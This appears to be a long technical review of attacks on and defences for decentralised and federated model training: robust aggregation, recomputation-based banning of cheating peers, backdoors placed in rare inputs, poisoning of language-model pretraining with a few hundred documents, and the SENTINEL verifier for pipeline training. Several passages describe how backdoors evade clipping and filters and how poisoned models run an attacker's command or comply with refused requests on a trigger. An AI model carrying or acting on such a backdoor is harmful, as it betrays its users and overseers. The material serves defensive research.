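Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a simple fix that works with any existing robust rule. The server shuffles the updates at random, divides them into small buckets, averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. Averaging an unusual peer's update with an ordinary one gives a result that is less unusual than the first update alone. With s updates per bucket, the variance among honest inputs falls by a factor of s.

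Buckets of two raised the coordinate-wise median from 80% to 96% in the test without attackers, and the geometric median from 79% to 91% under the mimic attack. Krum improved but remained poor under that attack, at 53%.

Bucketing doesn't help the two snow peers if the server takes the median. Averaging the ten updates in pairs gives five values. If the snow peers land in different pairs, which happens eight times out of nine, three values are +1 and two are −1.5. If they land together, four are +1 and one is −4. The median is +1 in both cases. Bucketing does help them under centred clipping when they land in different pairs. Starting from 0 with a radius of 1, centred clipping then gives 0.2, compared with 0.6 without bucketing.

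Bucketing also helps attackers, since one bad update spoils a whole bucket. Two attackers among ten peers send 20% of the updates but can control two of the five pairs, or 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky shuffle may not reduce the differences among honest inputs at all, and that an attacker can do the most harm in those rounds. It proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead, which gave consistently lower errors in its experiments. Bucketing isn't possible in a group of four hospitals because, as Malkani notes, tolerating one attacker takes more than two buckets, and four hospitals make only two pairs.

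### A floor under the error

Better formulas can reduce these losses only so far. Karimireddy and colleagues turned the ten-peer problem into a theorem about every possible training method. They write δ for the attackers' share of the peers and measure heterogeneity as

ζ² = average squared distance between an honest peer's gradient and the honest average

The gradients here are each peer's true gradients, without the noise from random batches. For any method, there is a set of honest peers and attackers that leaves

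squared length of the final gradient ≥ a constant × δ × ζ²

A fully trained model would have a gradient of zero, so this is error that training can't remove, even with more steps, more data per peer or faster computers. Doubling the attackers' share doubles this minimum error, and doubling the distances among honest peers quadruples it. The proof relies on the server being unable to tell whether a strange update came from a malicious peer or from an honest peer with rare data.

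If all ten peers in the example are honest, ζ² is 4, and the two snow peers account for four-fifths of it. An organiser who wants a strong guarantee against attackers therefore has a reason to recruit peers with similar data, which would exclude the snow peers.

Heterogeneity in honest peers' data also reduces the number of attackers a run can survive to below the classical limit of just under half the peers. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Robust Distributed Learning*, using a more realistic measure of how honest peers differ.

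Robust averaging can avoid this problem if the network is large enough to fit every honest peer's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero as training proceeds, so an attacker's update stands out more and more. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the true optimum in this case if there are not too many attackers, and they expect most practical networks to meet this condition. That is plausible for a large image classifier trained on the same pictures many times, but less so for a language model that is trained on most of its text only once and has to compromise among many kinds of text.

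### Small deviations that add up

Attackers can damage a model without sending outliers. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), 20% of the peers made small, coordinated changes to their updates. None of the defences of the time detected the changes, which cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

Honest peers disagree in every round, even when they all draw from the same data, because each computes its gradient on a different random batch. Suppose their values for a parameter follow a bell curve around the true gradient with a standard deviation of 1, and the attackers all report a value 0.5 too low. More than 60% of the honest values will be farther from the true gradient than the attackers' value is, so a rule that uses only this round's values has no good basis for rejecting the attackers.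 Over many rounds, the honest errors largely cancel out, but the attackers' errors add up because they are always in the same direction.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this defeats every rule that uses no information from earlier steps, including Krum and both medians. Even when all honest peers have the same data, attackers can cause an error that never disappears, proportional to their share of the peers and to the variance of the batch noise.

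The answer in *Learning from History* is for each peer to send a running average of its gradients, called worker momentum:

new message = (1 − β) × new gradient + β × previous message

With β at 0.99, each message is roughly the average of the last 100 gradients. The standard deviation of the honest values falls from 1 to about 0.1, but the attackers' shift is still 0.5. That shift is now about five standard deviations, which is large enough for a robust rule to limit their influence.

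The group tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 peers, 5 of them attackers in most runs and 11 in one. Momentum generally helped every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all the tests and came close to unattacked training even against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*.

But momentum doesn't help honest peers with rare data, such as the snow peers, because they also differ from the others in the same direction in every round. Averaging over rounds removes the noise from their messages and leaves that difference, so they stand out as clearly as the attackers do.

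It also depends on peers keeping the same identities. Karimireddy and colleagues assume the attackers are the same peers throughout, and suggest registering participants beforehand to prevent Sybil attacks. A run that anyone can join, such as Covenant-72B, loses much of that protection because an owner with a bad history can return under a new name.

### Recomputing gradients and banning cheats

A server can't tell from an odd update alone whether its sender cheated. It can find out by repeating the calculation. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combined centred clipping with random checks of this kind, and their protocol doesn't need a trusted server. Each step works as follows:

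1. A public random seed determines which examples each peer trains on, so anyone can repeat the peer's calculation.
2. Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into as many parts as there are peers and publishes a hash of every part as a commitment.
3. Each peer collects one part of the gradient from everyone, combines those pieces by centred clipping and sends the result back to all.
4. The peers jointly generate a random number that no attacker can predict or influence. It selects the validators and the peers they will check.
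5. A validator repeats its assigned peer's calculation instead of computing a gradient of its own. If the hashes don't match, it makes an accusation.
6. All the other peers repeat the disputed calculation. They ban the accused peer if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

A peer could also cheat in the third step by combining the pieces wrongly. To test for this, every peer broadcasts a single number for each part, calculated along a random direction that nobody knew in advance. If the clipping was correct, the numbers add up to zero.

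Some offences leave no proof, such as refusing to send data to one particular peer. In these cases, any peer may expel another but must leave the run too. At least one of the two is then an attacker, so attackers in the minority can't increase their share of the peers this way. If seven of 16 peers are malicious, removing one attacker and one honest peer leaves six of 14, and the malicious share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

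Gorbunov and colleagues tested seven attackers among 16 peers on CIFAR-10. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked together at every step. One validator per step was enough to restore accuracy after every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*, which took two. Using two of the 16 peers as validators takes an eighth of the computing power. The other defences failed against most of the attacks, and with the coordinate-wise median the model didn't learn properly even without an attack.

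The group usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps, about as expected. With one validator chosen at random, the chance that an honest peer checks an attacker starts at about 26% and falls as fewer attackers remain, so catching all seven should take around 37 steps on average. An attacker who cheats only once is much more likely to escape, and clipping then limits the damage.

In a further test, 16 machines trained ALBERT-large, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. Seven of the peers were again malicious, and training recovered after their attacks. The test did not include the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which had been the hardest to stop on CIFAR-10, because it was hard to carry out efficiently across real machines.

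Newcomers must compute correct gradients for many consecutive steps before their updates count. Someone who creates ninety fake peers would therefore need the computing power of ninety real ones, which makes this kind of attack, called a Sybil attack, harder but still possible.

Recomputation doesn't penalise honest peers for unusual gradients, because their calculations match when repeated. But it requires every peer to access the whole dataset, which removes the differences between peers' data that make the problem hard. A hospital couldn't contribute private records under this protocol. A volunteer with text in a rare language would have to publish it, and the organisers would have to add it to the shared data. Even then, clipping would reduce the effect of an unusual batch. At the stronger of the two settings Gorbunov and colleagues used, clipping shortened almost half of the vectors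 in normal training.

### Tests on language models

Recent tests of robust aggregation on language models are small. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) trained a 38-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, with seven honest peers and two attackers. They combined robust aggregation and worker momentum with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across directions. Under attack, the model predicted text better than models trained with either of two simpler optimizers. Their theory still contains an error floor that rises as honest peers' data differ more.

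*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) uses larger models, with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters. Alibaba and Meta had already trained these models, and the paper adapts them to sort text by topic. Covenant-72B is about 60 times the size of the larger model, and its peers trained it from scratch.

Computing time is one obstacle to larger tests. Krum compares every pair of updates, so doubling the number of peers roughly quadruples the work. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes a faster rule that strongly limits how far attackers can shift the result. The rule's running time grows slightly faster than the size of the input, and in the paper's experiments it stopped many known attacks with little loss of accuracy.

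Karimireddy and colleagues warn against using the median or Krum on language tasks, where a few very large gradient values can account for much of the average. In one skewed distribution they analyse, the mean is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26, and adding more honest peers does not close the gap.

Compression would make this worse. Covenant-72B's peers sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, so most entries in each update were zero. With 17 updates in a round, a coordinate-wise median could be non-zero only where at least nine peers had sent a value, which is at most 120 of the 4,096 places, or about 3%. A change that only one or two peers sent would never reach the model. Those peers would not send it again, because error feedback saves only the values a peer has held back.

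## Backdoors placed in rare inputs

Robust averaging limits the influence of updates that lie far from the rest. An attacker can keep its updates close to the rest and still teach the model something false if it picks inputs that almost no honest peer trains on. Most of the evidence comes from federated learning, in which phones, hospitals or other independent peers train a shared model on data that never leaves their machines. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of peers and averages the updates they return.

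Nobody can inspect the photographs or messages behind an update, because the method is designed to keep them private. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. The server then can't score or reject individual updates, so neither Gauntlet nor Krum would work in its usual form.

### One peer in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that one peer, selected for one round, could plant a backdoor. In one test, the attacker wanted a model that classified CIFAR-10 photographs to label cars with a racing stripe as birds. The attacker trained a copy that made this mistake but was otherwise accurate, then enlarged its update enough that averaging did not cancel it, as with the −59 in the ten-peer example. Backdoor accuracy, the share of targeted inputs that get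 the attacker's answer, rose at once to almost 100%, while accuracy on the ordinary task did not change.

The backdoors then faded at different speeds. A backdoor that mislabelled cars in front of a striped wall worked better than one that mislabelled green cars. In a second test, where the model predicted the next word in Reddit posts, backdoors attached to common phrases faded sooner than those attached to unusual ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that honest peers have more data resembling green cars and common phrases, so their training overwrites the false answers.

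### Southwest planes and Swedish sevens

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, turned this observation into a method. They define an edge-case input as one that the data source produces with probability at most p, where p is small but not zero. They exclude zero because inputs that the source never produces are easier to detect. Such an edge-case input looks ordinary to a person, and the model would normally classify it correctly, but it is unlikely to appear in the training or test data.

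The group tried five tasks, each starting from a model that already worked.

| Task | Starting accuracy | Peers | Rare inputs | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.7% | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 88% | 3,383 | Sevens from Swedish church records | 1 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 69.0% | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan dress | An unrelated label |
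| Mood of tweets (Sentiment140) | 75% | 1,948 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Next word (Reddit) | 18.9% | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word |

CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so a model that labels all of them as trucks can score as well on the standard test as one that labels them correctly. The attacker also trains the model on ordinary photographs, which keeps its other answers correct.

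Attackers made up only 0.5% to 1% of the peers. When they took part less often, the backdoor took longer to appear, but it still appeared if training ran for long enough.

Wang and colleagues then tested the attack against several defences, with an attacker present in every tenth round. An attacker that trained normally on falsified data got past norm clipping, which limits the length of each update, and past the geometric median. Krum stopped it, and Multi-Krum, a variant that accepts several updates per round, stopped it on the photographs but not on the tweets. An attacker that also controlled its own training and kept its update short got past every defence in this comparison. Krum even strengthened that attack, because when Krum selects a backdoored update, it doesn't average it with any honest ones.

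### Why honest training leaves the false answer alone

A peer's gradient depends only on the examples it trains on. If a peer has no Southwest planes in its data, it computes no loss on them, so its updates don't consistently move the model towards the right answer for those planes. The updates may still change that answer by accident, because all inputs share the same parameters.

The word-prediction model is the clearest example. About 94% of its parameters belonged to individual words, and each peer updated only the ones for words in its own posts. If few other peers used the words in the attacker's sentence, those words' parameters stayed close to the values the attacker had given them.

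Suppose one honest peer in 1,000 has correctly labelled examples of a rare input and the server selects 30 peers per round. The chance that a round includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

A correction then arrives about once every 34 rounds, while an attacker present in every tenth round teaches the false answer more than three times as often.

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) compared how long backdoors last on common and rare inputs. They planted backdoors in a single round with no limit on the attacker's update. A backdoor that made the model label ordinary sevens as ones almost disappeared within a few rounds, while one on European-style sevens lasted at least 200 rounds. They also used images of random noise, which no honest peer would have, and the model kept producing the false labels for many rounds.

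The attack weakens when honest peers hold some of the rare examples too. Wang and colleagues gave honest peers none, half or 90% of these examples, correctly labelled, and left the rest to the attacker. The backdoor became less effective in all five tasks as the honest peers' share grew, but it was still fairly strong when the examples were split evenly.

### Clipping and noise

Norm clipping shortens any update whose length exceeds a bound M:

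clipped update = update ÷ max(1, length of update ÷ M)

If M is 3, an update of length 60 shrinks to length 3, and an update of length 2 stays the same. This is centred clipping with the starting guess fixed at zero. The server can also add a little random noise to the average to blur small planted changes.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues reported good results from limiting the length of updates and from adding noise in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with one attacker among the 30 peers in every round. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. In most rounds at least 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the bound rarely affected them. A looser bound of 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but adding noise reduced the backdoor's success further.

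Sun and colleagues attacked different inputs from Wang and colleagues, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues allowed honest peers to have correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, so honest training could repair the damage. Lycklama and colleagues tested backdoors on both common and rare inputs, limiting the length of each update to 1.5 times the round's median. This limit blocked every attack that relied on a single round. When the attacker was present in every round, it kept the success rate of backdoors on common inputs below 10% throughout training, but backdoors on rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds for the sevens and 500 rounds for the planes.

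The bound also failed on common inputs when the attacker controlled enough peers. On the digits, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of each round's peers, but above 50% at 26.7%.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping was less effective on text than on images. Clipping lowered backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without reducing ordinary accuracy, but accuracy stayed at 60% to 70% for three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments. On tweets, clipping alone left backdoor accuracy at about 43%, and clipping with noise left it at about 35%.

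A server that uses secure aggregation can't measure the updates it needs to clip. To solve this, Lycklama and colleagues have each peer attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the hidden update is within the bound and reveals nothing else about it. A peer that trains correctly on false labels can still produce a valid proof.

In the *RoFL* experiments, attackers could also plant backdoors in rare inputs by falsifying labels while otherwise following the rules, though this often worked less well than manipulating the update directly. The protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues prevents this attack, but only because it doesn't let participants train on private data.

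Lycklama and colleagues argue that norm bounds are still valuable in practice, because a system that picks a few peers from hundreds of thousands of devices will rarely pick the same attacker repeatedly. That is reasonable for phones but not for Covenant-72B, where the repeated participation that makes the attack possible was normal. A well-rated peer there could return thousands of times, and each accepted peer supplied about 6% of the average, compared with 3.3% for the lone attacker in the digits test and 2.5% in the planes test. The 75 and 500 rounds come from small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how long an attack on a large language model would take.

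### Stricter filters and honest peers

The defences that best resisted falsified data also rejected the most updates from honest peers with unusual data. Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest peers and counted how often each peer's update was accepted. Krum never accepted an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one from an honest peer, but only when several of the ten were in the same round.

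In another test, 90 peers had similar data, and one of them also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from WOW Airlines. Krum kept out both the attacker and this peer, so the finished model was poor at recognising WOW planes. With no defence, the model learned to recognise them but also acquired the attacker's backdoor.

Noise had a similar drawback. At higher levels it suppressed the planes backdoor but lowered accuracy on all inputs, most of all on Southwest planes. One would expect this if accuracy on rare inputs depends on a few small updates, because noise that hides an attacker's small changes also hides those from honest participants.

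Using a smaller network is another partial defence. Wang and colleagues found that backdoors were harder to plant in narrow networks than in wide ones, though narrow networks also did worse on the ordinary task. The spare capacity that might let a large network fit every honest peer's data, and so avoid the drawbacks of robust averaging, also gives an attacker room to add a false answer on inputs that no honest peer has.

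### Inspecting what an update does

If length and distance are poor guides, a defender could examine the model's behaviour, but Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network ever differs from the correct function is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always succeeds. They also construct backdoors in regions so small that a gradient-guided search would almost certainly miss them. These are worst-case results, and real backdoors may be easier to find.

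Another theorem shows that if tiny changes to an input can fool a network, then changing the weights of one layer can plant a backdoor without altering the answers on a given set of other examples. The proof changes the weights so that the layer's output for a rare input matches its original output for the slightly altered version of that input. This requires the layer to have at least as many values as there are examples, including all those whose answers must stay the same, which is a hard condition to meet for a large dataset.

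Behavioural checks can still work well against particular attacks. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that adapt a shared language model without a central server, by exchanging adapters (small sets of extra parameters) with their neighbours. One malicious organisation could make its neighbours' models refuse prompts that contained a secret trigger, although the neighbours had never seen a poisoned example. The paper's defence, CHORUS, compares the behaviour of each incoming adapter with that of the receiver's own, and needs no shared test data or knowledge of the trigger. It cut the attack's success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%.

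That is a strong result for fine-tuning. Anyone planning to rely on such a filter in a run with varied data would also want to know how often it rejects an honest organisation whose text is unlike its neighbours'.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker in pipeline parallelism can plant a backdoor by controlling one intermediate stage of the pipeline, without controlling the data or the whole model. A trigger word lowered the model's alignment rate from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the attack still succeeded in 60% of cases.

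### About 250 documents

Poison can also reach a model through the text that every peer shares. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, inserting 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. With three repeats of each setting, they trained 72 models.

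The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The group counted it as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100.

The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough for both. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they came to

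250 × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text

This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to remove the response. The Southwest backdoor persists for the same reason.

Reading a random sample of the data would not help much. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, someone who read 1,000 random documents would have roughly a 0.16% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic search for gibberish would probably find these poisoned documents, but a less conspicuous behaviour would be harder to search for. Filters that remove low-quality web pages may not help either, since *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found no sign that they single out planted text.

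Each Covenant-72B peer processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, so 420,000 tokens is less than 4% of one peer's work in a round. This comparison doesn't show that a peer could have planted the backdoor so easily, because Souly and colleagues spread their documents through an ordinary training run, whereas a peer's update is compressed and averaged with other peers' updates. Their largest model was also less than a fifth the size of Covenant-72B.

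The study has other limits. The gibberish backdoor is only a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. A different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, gradually weakened when they continued training on clean text. They did plant a more harmful backdoor during fine-tuning, which made the model comply with requests it should refuse when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

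Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and then put the models through clean post-training. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 600-million-parameter model. The poisoned models' average scores on standard tests stayed within one point of an unpoisoned model's.

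So backdoors can survive ordinary post-training, and larger models were more vulnerable. But the poison made up 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much as in the 250 documents. The attack still worked occasionally at far lower rates, though reliably triggering a complex action seems to take much more poison than triggering gibberish.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor isn't fixed, at least in fine-tuning. It tried to train models to answer in German when speaking to someone called Michael. One model never answered Michael in German after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone, but did so 92% of the time in a single run with 2,500 poisoned examples and 97,500 clean ones. When there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the effect again. With 100,000 clean examples, a second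 model showed the behaviour with 500 poisoned examples but not with 400. Adding clean data is therefore an unreliable defence, since a moderate amount can strengthen the backdoor.

### What wider honest data would prevent

More varied honest data would help most against backdoors on natural inputs. If many peers had correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, their updates would keep pulling the model back to the right answer. A filter would also be less likely to flag those updates as unusual, as the Multi-Krum results suggest. But the aggregation rule has to accept them, and Krum would have discarded updates from the first few peers with such photographs. Organisers who want this protection need to recruit several peers with each kind of rare data, or add that data to the text or images that everyone trains on.

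Covering rare conditions with honest data would do much less against an artificial trigger. When Lycklama and colleagues added a small pixel pattern to common images, backdoors that clipping had previously blocked began to succeed, because the pattern had turned common inputs into rare ones. If the trigger is a pattern or phrase that never appears in the honest data, that data has no correct examples to counter the backdoor. Organisers could add such examples if they knew the trigger, but only the attacker knows it.

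## SENTINEL: checking peers that each hold only some of the layers

Gauntlet, Krum and centred clipping need every peer to send a complete update covering the same parameters. Data parallelism provides this, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* notes that most internet training runs, including Covenant-72B, have used it. In pipeline parallelism, peers hold different layers and exchange activations and gradients instead.

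*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) studies how dishonest peers can disrupt this exchange and proposes a way to catch them. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, the company behind the volunteer-trained pipeline models mentioned earlier.

### Why robust averaging doesn't work between layers

The layers that one peer holds make up a stage, and a large run has several copies of every stage. For example, eight peers might all hold layers 5 and 6, but each processes different text, so their activations differ even if everyone is honest. Averaging the activations for a recipe and a court ruling would give the next stage values that represent neither text. Robust aggregation can still protect the separate step in which the eight peers combine their parameter updates.

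A false activation affects every later layer and, through the loss, the gradients that return to all the layers. A false gradient affects only the layers before the attacker's. In both cases, honest peers pass on abnormal values they did not cause, so a simple check might accuse them too.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues proposed having a second peer repeat each peer's work. With 320 peers, 160 would train the model and 160 would check them. This catches every attack but halves the speed. Dolatabadi and colleagues report 6,483 tokens per second for this method and 12,966 for SENTINEL, though the first figure is exactly half the second and looks calculated rather than measured. Repeating only a random sample of the work would take less computation, but some attacks damage training within a few steps, before a sample is likely to include them.

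### How SENTINEL checks a peer

SENTINEL places trusted machines called verifiers between the pipeline's stages. The verifiers fit easily into SWARM parallelism, a method that Ryabinin and colleagues introduced in 2023 for pipelines of unreliable computers. In SWARM, a coordinating machine called a trainer sends each batch to an available peer in the first stage, collects the result and forwards it to an available peer in the next. If a peer drops out, the trainer uses another.

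The trainer already receives every signal, so it can also act as the verifier. It needs no GPU, and Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that it costs about $0.15 an hour to rent, compared with $1.21 for a peer's machine. They expect the organiser to run the trainers.

For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of past activations:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × mean of the stage's current activations

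With β at 0.9, this mostly reflects the last ten steps. A similar average for gradients uses 0.8, or about five steps. The verifier then measures how far each peer's signal is from the average in four ways:

- the mean absolute difference between the values;
- the squared distance after rescaling both sets of values to the same spread;
- the share of values with opposite signs;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how the two sets of values are distributed.

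It compares each result with the results for signals it accepted over the last 100 steps, and flags the peer if

|distance − median distance| ≥ k × (upper quartile − lower quartile)

Suppose the median is 0.20, the quartiles are 0.18 and 0.22, and k is 2. The verifier then flags any distance of 0.28 or more, or of 0.12 or less. The lower limit should catch a lazy peer that returns something very close to the running average. The verifier adjusts k to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level, such as 1%.

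The verifier flags a signal that fails any one of the four tests. It leaves that signal out of the running average and tells the other verifiers not to blame peers that handle the same batch later. During the backward pass, it sends the affected peers the running average of past gradients instead of the batch's own gradients. The flagged peer keeps receiving work as usual, which conceals that it has been flagged.

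Five violations lead to a ban, but 100 clean steps in a row remove one violation. A distance about 100 times over the limit means an immediate ban.

All of this requires a reliable starting average, so only honest peers take part in the first 1,000 steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that an organiser could start with 40 of its own machines and then admit 280 public ones. The organiser also keeps the first and last layers on trusted machines throughout training, because those layers handle the text and compute the loss.

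### What happened under attack

The main experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps on web text, using 128 peers split into 16 stages of eight. In the tests below, a quarter of the peers in each attacked stage were malicious, but only a quarter of those were attacking at any one time. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| False signal | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
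|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations: values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations: random values with realistic statistics | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Activations: added noise | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients: random values with realistic statistics | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
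| Gradients: all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: about 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL works very well against the attacks that would otherwise ruin the run. It took an average of 6.5 steps to ban peers that sent zeros as activations. The running average is essential. When the verifier compared delayed activations only with the current step's average, more than three-quarters of its accusations were false and the loss rose to 6.25.

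In a harder test, three of the eight peers in each attacked stage were malicious and used a random mix of attack methods. On one dataset, the published percentages correspond to catching 36 of 39 attackers and wrongly accusing seven honest peers. The final loss was 3.83, almost the same as it was without an attack.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested 256 peers with the small model and 176 peers with a 4-billion-parameter model. With the larger model, SENTINEL caught only 69% of the attackers, but the final loss was 3.71, close to the unattacked run's 3.67. In a SWARM test on 128 rented cloud machines with simulated attackers, training continued normally with SENTINEL and broke down without it.

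### Attacks that stay hidden

The worst undetected attack in the table reversed the signs of about 1% of gradient values. It raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which increases perplexity by 19%, from about 46 to 54. Most people training a language model would care about an increase that large, though Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the impact of undetected attackers as negligible.

Reversed gradients are probably hard to detect because gradients from different texts point in different directions, so their running average is close to zero. If the average is 0.1, an honest value of 3 is 2.9 away from it and an attacker's reversed value of −3 is 3.1 away, which is nearly the same. Activations are easier to check if their average is far from zero. With an average of 2, an honest value of 3 is 1 away and a reversed value of −3 is 5 away.

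A theorem in the paper shows that if the threshold is fixed and fewer than half the peers in each stage are malicious, attacks that stay under the threshold can push training away from a good solution only by an amount proportional to the threshold. That amount also depends on how strongly later layers amplify a small change, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the remaining harm will be small in practice.

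One test used an attacker that knew how SENTINEL worked. It kept its own running average and pushed its signals steadily in a chosen direction. SENTINEL caught every peer that did this. However, the attacker based its signals on an average that was 22 steps old for activations and 11 for gradients. A more careful attacker could estimate its own distances and reduce the push until they looked normal.

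Coordination helps attackers too. SENTINEL remained effective when up to 60% of the malicious peers attacked together, but false accusations rose sharply beyond that.

The paper aims to prevent attackers from disrupting training and leaves backdoors out of its scope. This gap matters because Ersoy and colleagues showed that an attacker controlling a single intermediate stage can plant a backdoor. The theorem limits the size of hidden changes, but a backdoor may need only small ones.

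### Honest peers with unusual text

Trainers supply the text that peers in the middle stages of a SWARM pipeline process. The owner of such a peer therefore doesn't lose influence for having unusual data, the way the Swiss hospital did under robust averaging. But an unusual batch can still produce activations far from the running average, and the verifier may then flag the honest peer that processed it.

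Dolatabadi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens with rare text. Their training data was general web text, and the seven false accusations in the mixed test don't show which batches caused them. SENTINEL's rules suggest that unusual text could cause two problems.

Honest peers could collect violations by chance. If one batch in 50 triggers a flag at random, a peer will have five violations after about 250 steps on average, not counting any forgiveness. Its chance of getting through the next 100 steps without a flag is only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Random routing would spread this risk over all the peers but wouldn't remove it.

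The model could also fail to learn from the unusual text. When the verifier flags a batch, it replaces the batch's gradients with an average of earlier ones, so the affected layers get a typical update instead of one based on the unusual text. It also leaves the batch out of the running average and the record of accepted distances, so the next batch of the same kind will look just as unusual.

SENTINEL does allow for changes that affect most peers. If it flags more than half of the peers in a stage, it treats this as a shift in the data, clears them all and updates the average. This would help if the organiser switched the whole run from web pages to computer code, but not if a single batch was in a rare language.

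Dolatabadi and colleagues report that temporarily replacing honest signals had no visible effect on the loss curves. This is reassuring for ordinary text, but the average loss would barely change if the model stopped learning from one batch in a million.

False accusations can also be much more common than in the main tests. When attackers sent old activations to a 1.2-billion-parameter model, only 37.5% of the peers that SENTINEL accused were malicious. Three in eight peers in each attacked stage were malicious, so accusing every peer in those stages would have produced the same percentage. The paper acknowledges the need to reduce false positives in this case.

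### An honest majority in every stage

SENTINEL assumes that attackers make up less than half of each stage, which is stricter than requiring an honest majority overall. The experiments spread attackers evenly across stages, but a public run would have to assign newcomers at random. If a quarter of 128 peers were malicious and all peers were assigned at random to 16 stages of eight, the assumption would fail in at least one stage more than 80% of the time.

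The paper gives a formula for how many attackers a run can tolerate if the chance of losing the honest majority in any stage must stay below ε:

attackers ≤ peers ÷ 2 − stages × √(peers per stage ÷ 2 × ln(stages ÷ ε))

For 16 stages of eight peers each and ε at 1%, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee. With 100 peers per stage, it allows 492 attackers among 1,600 peers, or about 31%. Random assignment is therefore much safer in runs with many copies of each stage.

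Attackers who hold a majority in one stage could also exploit the rule for data shifts. If they all sent abnormal signals at once, the verifier would clear them.

### Models that nobody can copy in full

Pluralis wants to pay contributors from the income a model earns, which is difficult if any of them can download it and use it for free. Pipeline parallelism gives each peer only part of the model, but an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every part.

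To prevent this, *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes changing the parameters regularly so that parts from different times don't fit together. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its input by 3 and the next begins by multiplying by 5, which gives 15. The protocol can double the first number and halve the second:

6 × 2.5 = 15

Later it multiplies the first number by 4 and divides the second by 4:

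24 × 0.625 = 15

The model works the same way each time, but an attacker who copied the 6 earlier and the 0.625 later, then multiplied them, would get 3.75. The actual protocol uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, and the peers discard each matrix after applying it. Newcomers must wait for two changes before joining so that they can't collect neighbouring stages from consecutive versions.

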